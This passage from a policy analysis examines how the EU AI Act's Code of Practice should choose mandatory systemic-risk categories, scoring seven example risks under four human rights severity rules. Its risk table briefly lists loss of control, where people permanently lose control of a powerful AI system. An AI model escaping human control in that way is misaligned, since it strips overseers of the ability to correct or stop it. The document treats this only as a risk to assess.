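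In the first round, most of the reports had no separate section on fundamental rights. By the third, all except YouTube's did. The reports also became better organised, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. None covered the full range of rights in the EU Charter. Platforms generally chose a few, typically "the most visible or least contested ones". None assessed privacy meaningfully, although all five collect vast amounts of personal data. YouTube, for example, mostly considered whether third parties could get hold of people's data, and paid little attention to its own advertising and profiling.

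TikTok named the five rights it considered most relevant, without explaining how it had chosen them. It then gave fundamental rights as a whole a single rating of "medium", which could obscure serious danger to one right if several others were safe. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not disclose the thresholds between them. Facebook and Instagram used almost the same sentence to describe how moderation could go wrong, and neither reported how often this had happened.

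ECNL compared the assessments with the platforms' own statistics. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after 483,750 complaints, or 51 per cent. TikTok restored posts after about 43 per cent of complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98 per cent accurate. TikTok's two figures can both be accurate. A platform that removed 100 million posts and was right about 98 per cent of them would still have made 2 million mistakes, and the people affected by those mistakes are the most likely to complain. A platform seriously assessing freedom of expression would have explained this, but ECNL found no such explanation in either report.

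Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, were also disappointed when they compared the second round of reports with the first. They checked, among other things, whether platforms attributed risks to their own design or only to misuse by others. According to Arning's *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, they found no relevant progress. All these reviewers are advocates and looked at some of the same platforms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among reviewers with different interests would be. But readers can easily check their specific complaints against the reports.

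A mandatory category therefore made companies write about fundamental rights, which most of the German companies did not do for their indirect suppliers. Companies could still choose which rights to write about, because "fundamental rights" covers everything from privacy to the right to strike. A company can formally comply and still avoid the subject that would embarrass it most.

The EFF, a digital rights organisation in the United States, objects that the law's categories, such as negative effects on fundamental rights, are so vague that they invite politicisation. A government could, for example, press a platform to treat lawful criticism as a risk to civic discourse. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues against having the Commission define the standards more precisely, because public authorities are themselves bound by guarantees of free expression. It would have the Commission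 set the procedure and leave civil society to refine the standards over time. That can work only if companies publish enough about their assessments for outsiders to challenge them. The concern about speech is much weaker for a narrow category such as bias in hiring, where nobody has to decide which opinions are harmful.

### AI developers

AI developers have published much less than the platforms. In its latest benchmark, World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) found that 38 per cent of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. A few earlier documents come close, such as the summary Google published in 2019 of BSR's assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. The tool was narrow and had a known purpose, so BSR could examine specific customers and misuses, which is much harder for a general-purpose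 model.

Meta reports on human rights every year. But according to ECNL, Facebook's assessment of fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act referred to this wider work without summarising the results or explaining which risks mattered in the EU. A company can therefore have a serious human rights programme and still leave its findings out of the assessment that a regulator reads. The same could easily happen under the Code if one team ranks human rights risks and another writes the safety framework.

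The frameworks that developers wrote before the Code existed are fairly direct evidence of which risks they prioritize when the choice is left to them. According to the joint letter of 2025, only one of the frameworks that the Code's chairs cited dealt meaningfully with human rights. The companies had a reason for this, since they designed the frameworks for catastrophes and dealt with bias through content rules and ordinary product testing. But ordinary product testing doesn't require a team to set a level of bias at which the company would hold the model back.

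Under the Code, a fifth risk would appear in a signatory's model report, where the signatory describes to the AI Office how it identified and assessed a particular model's risks. The AI Office can therefore see whether a signatory has considered discrimination and why it went no further. The public usually can't, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A signatory might examine privacy carefully without publishing anything about it.

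According to its public documents, OpenAI still has no settled method for assessing manipulation, even though that assessment is mandatory, so it is unlikely to volunteer to assess another unfamiliar risk. It does add one subject to the Code's four, AI self-improvement, but this is close to loss of control and the same specialists can study both. One company can't represent all 21 signatories, but OpenAI's practice is consistent with evidence from other industries that companies most readily extend their assessments to risks resembling those they already study.

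Signatories also have an incentive to conclude that their model's bias is not a systemic risk. If a signatory concludes that it is, it has to pay for a full assessment, set acceptance criteria and perhaps delay a release, rather than just write a few paragraphs. This can affect a close decision even when the company acts in good faith, and the meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" leaves many decisions close.

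### Knowledge of context

The best argument for discretion is that a company knows things about its business that no legislator could list. The German reports contain several examples. Jenoptik, which makes optical equipment, reassessed its suppliers in Israel when the conflict in the Middle East escalated. BASF learned of degrading conditions and underage labour on two farms in Brazil that grew seed for one of its suppliers. It investigated on site and had the work stopped, and the contract with one farm ended. Daimler Truck noticed from repeated complaints that problems in road haulage often came from layers of subcontracting, which its standard checks had not always revealed.

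These accounts come from the companies themselves, and nobody has verified Daimler Truck's. But they are plausible, and an official in Brussels with a fixed list would not have known to look at those farms. An AI provider has similar knowledge. It may see from its usage data that thousands of small landlords have begun to use its model to choose tenants, months before any researcher publishes on it.

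However, the companies in these examples all used their knowledge to decide where to look for a harm already on their list. BASF, for instance, already knew that child labour counts as a human rights risk. Knowledge of context is much less useful for deciding whether discrimination is a systemic risk at all, because that depends mostly on how a company interprets Article 3(65). The landlords are therefore a reason to let the provider test tenant selection before poetry, but not to let it skip discrimination.

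Some categories will be irrelevant to some models, which is an argument for giving providers discretion. A provider whose model writes almost nothing but software might waste months assessing bias in decisions about people, but it should be able to show how people use its model and explain in a page or two why the risk is low. The companies in the German examples also got much of their knowledge from outside. Daimler Truck relied on complaints, campaigners' reports and the press. But people rejected by a landlord's software usually don't know that a model was involved, so an AI provider can't wait for a complaint before assessing the risk.

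## Rules that would turn the tests into mandatory categories

Companies mostly assess the risks they have to assess, so risks left off a mandatory list are likely to go unassessed. The UN tests alone do not determine which risks the list should include. Principle 24 helps a company decide which of its own harms to address first, whereas a mandatory list needs the same threshold for every provider.

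Suppose one provider's model is mostly used to write software, and another's is mostly used as a companion by lonely people. Leaked personal data might be the gravest human rights risk for the first provider but only the sixth gravest for the second, well below the risk that the model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Both rankings could be correct, but a mandatory list has to include leaked data for both providers or for neither.

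### From a ranking to a threshold

A legislator could require each provider to assess its own five gravest risks in full. This would stay closest to Principle 24, but providers would report on different risks, so the AI Office could not compare their reports. A provider with nine grave risks could also skip four.

Alternatively, a regulator could treat all frontier models as if one company had made them, rank their risks once, and require every developer to assess the top five. Developers' reports would then be comparable, but the number five would still be arbitrary, and the sixth risk might be almost as bad as the fifth.

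A third approach describes each level of severity in words that mean the same thing at every company, such as "death" instead of "among our worst harms". Every risk that reaches a certain level then goes on the list, however long it gets. The UNGPs already treat severity as absolute in places, such as when they call for more elaborate due diligence where risks are more severe. But they don't set a level at which a duty begins, so someone has to choose one.

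### The state's duty to protect

The tests were also written to guide companies, while a mandatory list is a public rule. Under the first pillar of the UNGPs, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. EU member states regulate AI models largely through the EU, so choosing the mandatory categories is part of how they carry out that duty.

This affects which reasons can justify a short list. A company may postpone work on a lesser risk because its staff are busy with a graver one. A legislature that leaves the same risk off the list decides for every provider, including those with plenty of staff. It needs a different reason, such as evidence that another law already deals with the risk.

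The UN human rights office examined states' responsibilities in a report on AI and due diligence, published on 18 June 2026. As CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises it, states cannot leave AI governance to companies. They must regulate private firms, including developers, all along the value chain, and should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office also wants these processes to detect harms that build up across a group, especially a historically marginalised one.

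The report strongly supports the view that states should make companies look for harm to people's rights. It is less helpful for deciding which categories to put in the Code, because the high-risk areas it names are uses of AI, such as policing, border control, welfare and the military, and a provider of a general-purpose model may serve all of them or none.

Volker Türk, who heads the office, has called for mandatory human rights due diligence in the design, development and deployment of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*. In an open letter in September, Türk described voluntary self-regulation by frontier companies as "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)). That is an argument against letting providers alone choose which risks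 to assess, but a legislator would still have to decide whether leaked personal data belongs on the mandatory list.

### HUDERIA

The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is the official method for rating AI risks from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It is meant for public bodies and companies that build or use AI systems, and its tests are very close to the UN's. A team first studies the system and its setting, and rates each possible harm on scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The team then decides whether the system needs the remaining steps, which are consultation, a detailed assessment and a mitigation plan. This decision, called triage, serves much the same purpose as screening under the Code.

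HUDERIA lets national authorities or the project team decide how to combine the ratings and what threshold to use for triage. It suggests that a method may take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, which is close to the UN office's view that one test can be enough. It differs from the UN office on probability, because it allows a team to stop after triage if the harms it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". A team could therefore drop a possible pandemic just because it thought one improbable.

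In a confidential draft that Statewatch later published, the Council of Europe's secretariat promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and planned to attach the method to a future legal instrument, but it left the formula to states. The final version is not binding, and states may use as much or as little of it as they like.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an earlier proposal for the Council of Europe, did include a formula. Answers to its questionnaire would automatically determine which risks a project team should examine further. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes the scoring. Severity, which combined gravity and the number of people affected, could contribute up to 6 points and likelihood up to 4, and the team added the two. Severity counted for more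 because it is the predominant factor in human rights risk, but the proposal did not explain why the ratio should be 6 to 4.

Mantelero found other problems. The gravity scale tied how bad a harm was to how long it lasted, so only catastrophic harms counted as irreversible. But a worker who loses a finger suffers an irreversible harm that is hardly catastrophic. The lowest band for the number of people affected covered everything up to 10,000. A health system that discriminated against all 5,000 people in a country who had a certain rare disease would get the lowest rating for numbers, although it had harmed the entire group.

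### Four rules

The worked example below tests four possible rules for the Code, each using ratings from 1 to 4. Mantelero prefers four levels partly because a four-level scale has no middle option for an undecided assessor to choose.

| Rating | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or brief distress | Up to 10,000 people | Victims are soon back where they were | Under 1% |
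| 2 | A real but limited loss, such as a month's wages | 10,001 to 100,000 | Money or effort restores nearly everything | 1% to 10% |
| 3 | Serious damage to livelihood, health or private life | 100,001 to 1 million | Restoration is partial, or few victims obtain it | 10% to 50% |
| 4 | Death, grave injury or something comparable, such as sexual violence | Over 1 million | Nothing restores what victims lost | Over 50% |

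The bands for scope come from the 2021 proposal, in spite of their flaws, because they are real ones. Probability means the chance that a harm of the rated size will happen within three years with the help of a frontier model. The rules are:

- One-test rule: a risk is mandatory if it scores 4 on scale, scope or irremediability.
- All-tests rule: it is mandatory if it scores at least 3 on each of the three.
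- Total-score rule: it is mandatory if the three ratings add up to at least 10 out of 12.
- Multiplication rule: it is mandatory if that total, multiplied by the probability rating, comes to at least 24 out of 48.

No source proposes any of these as a rule for the Code. The one-test rule is a stricter version of the UN human rights office's guidance. The total-score rule adds ratings together, an idea taken from the 2021 proposal, and the multiplication rule resembles the way many companies fill in a heat map. The all-tests rule, the thresholds and the wording of the levels were invented for this comparison.

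### Seven risks

An assessor has to rate a particular event, because "cyber offence" covers everything from a stolen password to a national emergency. The ratings below are for a severe but plausible case of each risk. The three severity ratings must also measure harm to the same people. Otherwise an attack could score 4 on scale because ten patients died and 4 on scope because 30 million people could not open a website.

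All of the ratings are illustrative. They rest on the evidence in earlier sections, but another assessor could reasonably disagree with many of them.

| Risk and case | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN: an engineered pathogen spreads | 4: people die | 4: it could reach millions | 4: death is final | 1: an attack needs much more than a model |
| Loss of control: people permanently lose control of a powerful AI system | 4: it could kill | 4: it could affect everyone | 4: nobody can regain control | 1: experts disagree widely |
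| Cyber offence: hospitals across a country lose their systems | 4: patients could die | 3: several hundred thousand need urgent care | 4: death is final | 2: break-ins have happened, but not on this scale |
| Harmful manipulation: a campaign misleads voters in a national election | 2: each voter makes one choice on false grounds | 4: it reaches several million | 3: a new vote would repair only part of the damage | 2: nobody has shown a campaign this effective |
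| Discrimination in hiring: many employers' tools share one model's bias | 3: people lose work | 3: about 600,000 applicants | 3: few learn why they were rejected | 3: bias is well documented, its total effect is not |
| Non-consensual intimate images: users make fake nudes of people they know | 4: sexual violence | 2: perhaps tens of thousands of victims | 4: nobody can retrieve every copy | 4: it is already happening |
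| Leakage of personal data: a model repeats private details from its training data | 2: mostly distress, or fraud that victims can contain | 3: several hundred thousand people | 3: people can change a password but not a medical history | 3: models do this, but a leak this large is less certain |

The four rules produce four different lists.

| Risk | One-test | All-tests | Total score | Multiplication |
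|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | 12, mandatory | 12 |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | 12, mandatory | 12 |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | 11, mandatory | 22 |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | – | 9 | 18 |
| Discrimination in hiring | – | Mandatory | 9 | 27, mandatory |
| Intimate images | Mandatory | – | 10, mandatory | 40, mandatory |
| Leakage of personal data | – | – | 8 | 24, mandatory |

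The one-test rule comes closest to the current Code, with the same four risks plus intimate images. The multiplication rule leaves out all four of the Code's specified risks and includes the other three. CBRN gets the highest possible severity rating but ties for last place because its probability rating is 1.

Discrimination is on the all-tests list but not the one-test list, because it rates as serious on every test but doesn't reach the top rating on any. This counts against treating the one-test rule as the UN approach, since the UN human rights office includes systematic discrimination among the gross abuses that always deserve priority, and its guide doesn't require a harm to reach the top of a scale. But if a rating of 3 on any one test were enough, all seven risks would be mandatory.

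A worse problem arises when severe harm affects fewer people. A risk that would certainly kill 9,000 people scores 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for irremediability. Its total of 9 fails the total-score rule, and its low scope rating fails the all-tests rule. Only the one-test rule makes it mandatory whatever its probability. The risk to the twelve people with the rare inherited disorder would get the same ratings.

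### Changing one rating

Discrimination misses the one-test list by one step. If the biased tools affected 1.1 million applicants instead of 600,000, its scope score would rise to 4 and assessing it would become mandatory. Nobody knows the number of affected applicants precisely enough to tell whether discrimination belongs on the list.

The next table shows which risks would join or leave each list if an assessor moved just one of their ratings by one step.

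| Rule | Risks that one step could move |
|---|---|
| One-test | Manipulation, discrimination, leakage |
| All-tests | Cyber offence, manipulation, discrimination, intimate images, leakage |
| Total score | Manipulation, discrimination, intimate images |
| Multiplication | All except intimate images |

The classifications of CBRN and loss of control are very stable under the three rules that leave out probability. Under the multiplication rule, raising the estimated probability of a CBRN attack from "under 1 per cent" to "1 to 10 per cent" doubles its score to 24 and makes it mandatory. Ranking by expected deaths has the same weakness, because it also depends on the probability estimate.

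The bands matter as much as the ratings. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) gives an example of each of four sizes of affected population. A health insurer's 1.2 million customers are "large", and the 50 million users of a national identity system are "very large". If an assessor kept the top rating for numbers near 50 million, a campaign that misled five million voters would score 3 for scope. It would then have no rating of 4 and would drop off the one-test list. (The example of a "small" population is a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, for which the Council of Europe counts the charity's 60 employees and not the survivors.)

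The choice of case can also produce odd results. Suppose an assessor rated an ordinary data theft instead of the hospital attack, giving it 2 for scale, 3 for scope and 2 for irremediability. The severity total would fall from 11 to 7, but such thefts are almost certain to happen, so the score after multiplying by likelihood would rise from 22 to 28. Cyber offence would then become a mandatory category, even though it did not qualify when the assessor rated the deadly hospital attack.

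Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They recommend working from general situations down to specific ones, and argue that models with systemic risk need a wider set of these scenarios than high-risk systems do. A rule based on this approach could make a category mandatory if any plausible case within it qualifies. That would stop an assessor from choosing a convenient case, but it would also lengthen the list of mandatory categories.

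### Too many risks

The main practical objection to the one-test rule is that it would let in too many risks. The example has only seven candidates, but the Code's examples for screening also include child sexual abuse material, public mental health and the environment. Someone could probably describe a case of each that scores 4 on at least one test. If every conceivable death counted, the list would have no end, because a widely used model might also give one patient a fatal dose, recommend a poisonous mushroom or talk a driver through a dangerous repair.

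A plausibility requirement like OpenAI's would remove some of these. Grouping similar harms would also help, since one category for dangerous advice could cover the dose, mushroom and repair examples.

Regulators could also vary the depth of the assessment. HUDERIA takes a "graduated" approach, in which teams do more work on more severe and more probable harms. Testing a model with invented job applications costs far less than a laboratory study of biological misuse, so a longer list need not divert many virologists. Companies might reduce the lighter assessments to a few paragraphs, as several platforms did with fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act. The Code could guard against this by setting a minimum, such as one test of the model itself and an estimate of how many people the harm could affect.

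Leaving a risk off the mandatory list also wouldn't let companies ignore it. Even in its early draft, the Council of Europe said teams must address all adverse impacts, whatever order they chose.

### Ratings that suit the rater

A provider that rated its own risks would have good reason to prefer a 3 to a 4. It might not have to lie to get a lower score, because it could split the category into smaller ones. If it treated the 600,000 rejected applicants as 27 national problems, each would involve about 22,000 people. Scope would fall to 2 in every country, so discrimination would fail the all-tests rule in each of them. A campaigner could do the opposite by merging hiring with housing, credit and school admissions until the total passed a million.

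Giving points for safeguards also creates an opportunity to game the score. Mantelero describes a Canadian government questionnaire that reduces a project's risk score by 15 per cent once its safeguards earn 80 per cent of the available points. Mantelero found no evidence for either figure. A team at 79 per cent would have a strong incentive to add one more form just to reach the threshold.

Most of this becomes harder if one public body defines the categories and rates them once for all providers, before it knows whose model will be affected. That body should also publish its reasons. Mantelero recommends recording every choice in the design of a risk scale, so that outsiders can challenge a particular rating instead of arguing with the final list. Lobbying would continue, but it would have to concern things people can check, such as the number of applicants.

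### Arithmetic with ordered labels

The numbers 1 to 4 in the example rank harms by seriousness but don't show how much worse one is than another. A death, scored 4, is worse than a lost job, scored 3, but it is not 4/3 as bad. Mantelero similarly notes that nobody can measure how much a credit-scoring system discriminates in the exact way that a sensor measures the temperature of a room.

This matters because another equally valid set of labels can change the result. Manipulation and discrimination both total 9. If the four levels were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, manipulation would score 14 and discrimination 12. If they were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, manipulation would score 11 and discrimination 12. The ranking of the two risks reverses even though both sets keep the levels in the same order.

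Adding and multiplying also produce different rankings from the same evidence. If an assessor adds the probability rating to the severity total, CBRN scores 13, ahead of discrimination with 12 and leakage with 11. If the assessor multiplies them, CBRN scores 12, behind discrimination with 27 and leakage with 24.

The one-test and all-tests rules are just as consistent as a rough calculation. They only require an assessor to check whether a rating has reached a certain level, so renumbering the levels doesn't affect them. Defenders of scoring can also argue that officials who refuse to calculate will still weigh the tests in their heads, where nobody can inspect the result. This is a fair argument for writing ratings down, but it doesn't justify adding or multiplying them.

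Mantelero's own solution is a grid with descriptive labels instead of numbers. One side shows how grave the harm is, and the other how much effort it would take to reverse. Experts decide which combinations count as low, medium, high or very high severity. This avoids false arithmetic, but the experts still have to decide whether a very grave harm that is easy to reverse is "high" or "medium". Mantelero would also have them design a grid for each situation and assess every right separately, so that good data protection can't make up for discrimination. This approach suits an organisation assessing one AI system, which is Mantelero's subject, but a list for all providers has to use the same grid everywhere.

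The most defensible of these rules is probably a combination that avoids arithmetic, under which a risk would be mandatory if it scored 4 on any one test or at least 3 on all of them. In the example, this makes six categories mandatory and leaves out only leaked personal data. Changing a score by one step could still move manipulation, discrimination or leakage into or out of the mandatory group, so the combination is no less stable than the one-test rule. It also includes discrimination without making every risk with a single 3 mandatory. Probability would matter only for deciding whether a case was plausible at all.

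### The people the ratings concern

Nobody asked a rejected job applicant or a victim of fake nudes about the ratings in the example. Asking affected people could change the result. Manipulation scored 2 for scale because most voters would make one bad choice and otherwise live as before. Members of a minority whom a campaign had scared away from the polls might well rate its scale 3, which would put manipulation on the all-tests list.

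Under HUDERIA's procedure for this, the team identifies who could be affected, paying particular attention to people who are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. The team then considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice, and chooses a suitable way to consult. But the Council of Europe lets the team decide whether to consult.

A general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, so a provider can't consult everybody. The body that writes the list could do better by consulting on one category at a time. It could ask equality bodies and jobseekers about hiring, and hospital staff and patients about cyber-attacks. CBRN is harder, because nobody can identify the victims of a future pandemic. Doctors and survivors of past outbreaks could describe the harm, but not how likely it is.

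Consultation also shouldn't be treated as a vote. People with direct experience of a harm know a great deal about how grave it is (scale) and whether a remedy works (irremediability), but usually much less about how many others it affects, so it would make sense to rely on them mainly for the first two.

### Keeping the list up to date

Any fixed list will go out of date. Someone who rated cyber offence in early 2026 would have missed the break-ins of that summer. Leslie and colleagues wanted their own framework reviewed regularly because new uses and unexpected advances could create unforeseen risks.

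New evidence about probability arrives every few months, so the multiplication rule would need constant revision. A list based on severity would need fewer revisions, because the gravity of a death doesn't change and a court judgment or a new remedy only occasionally changes how reversible a harm is. That would give providers time to hire specialists and develop tests.

A yearly review of the list of categories, with an extra one after a serious incident, would probably be enough. Adding a category should be easier than removing one, because a low number of incidents may mean the assessments are working. The review would also need evidence about risks outside the list, which providers may never have tested for.

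### Who could decide

Parliament and the Council have the best claim to choose the threshold. Whether harm to 600,000 jobseekers should count as much as a small chance of a pandemic is a political question, and voters can hold legislators to account for the answer. Legislation can also bind companies that refuse to sign a code. Passing legislation is usually slow, although the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images went from the Council's negotiating position to law in a few months. A category in a statute is also hard to revise when the evidence changes.

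The AI Office could revise ratings much faster. It receives incident reports and signatories' model reports, so it has evidence that legislators and the public can't see. But it has a small staff, and its officials are unelected. It would also have to check the assessments it chose to require, which might tempt it to keep the list short.

Providers know the most about their own models, but they also pay for any assessment they decide is necessary. Recording their reasons makes a careless decision easier to criticise, but mostly for the AI Office, because the public may see only a summary.

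These bodies could share the work. The legislature would set the rule and describe the levels, or the Code would if the legislature did not. The AI Office would rate each category and publish its reasons. A provider could ask to leave out a category for a particular model by showing, for example, that its customers use the model only to write software. A provider would therefore have to justify not assessing discrimination. This arrangement is not in any of the sources.

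Such exemptions should have limits. A provider's belief that its customers would never make a weapon is a poor reason to skip assessing CBRN risks, because one dishonest customer is enough to cause the harm. Evidence of how customers ordinarily use a model is much more informative about hiring bias, since most of that harm comes from ordinary use.

### What a revised Code could change

Some of these rules could be adopted without amending the AI Act. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice, and requires a code's measures for assessing systemic risks to take account of their severity and probability. A revised Code could therefore define severity by scale, scope and irremediability, add a fifth or sixth specified risk, or let providers rebut a presumption in favour of assessment. The Act's definition of risk doesn't require multiplying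 severity by probability, but a rule that ignored probability would be easier to challenge, so a plausibility requirement would be useful legally as well as practically.

A code cannot change the definition in Article 3(65), however, so a severity rule could only choose among risks that are already systemic. On the strict reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities", hiring bias, intimate images and leaked data are excluded before anyone rates them, because weaker models cause them too. The human rights tests could then shorten the current list of four categories but not add to it. The one-test rule would keep all four, the all-tests and total-score rules would remove manipulation, and the multiplication rule would remove all four.

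On the looser reading, the drafters could add a category for hiring bias that the most advanced models contribute, such as bias that appears only when a model handles a whole recruitment process by itself. This category would be narrower than campaigners want and would leave the cruder bias of cheap models to other laws. The AI Office could first issue guidance on what "specific" means.

If the AI Office insisted on the strict reading, only Parliament and the Council could make the other categories mandatory under Article 55. Signatories to the Code could still promise to assess risks that the Act doesn't cover, but the AI Office would probably have no power to fine them for breaking that promise. Signatories could also withdraw if the Code became too demanding, and unless the Act had been amended, they could then comply with the Act without assessing the other categories.
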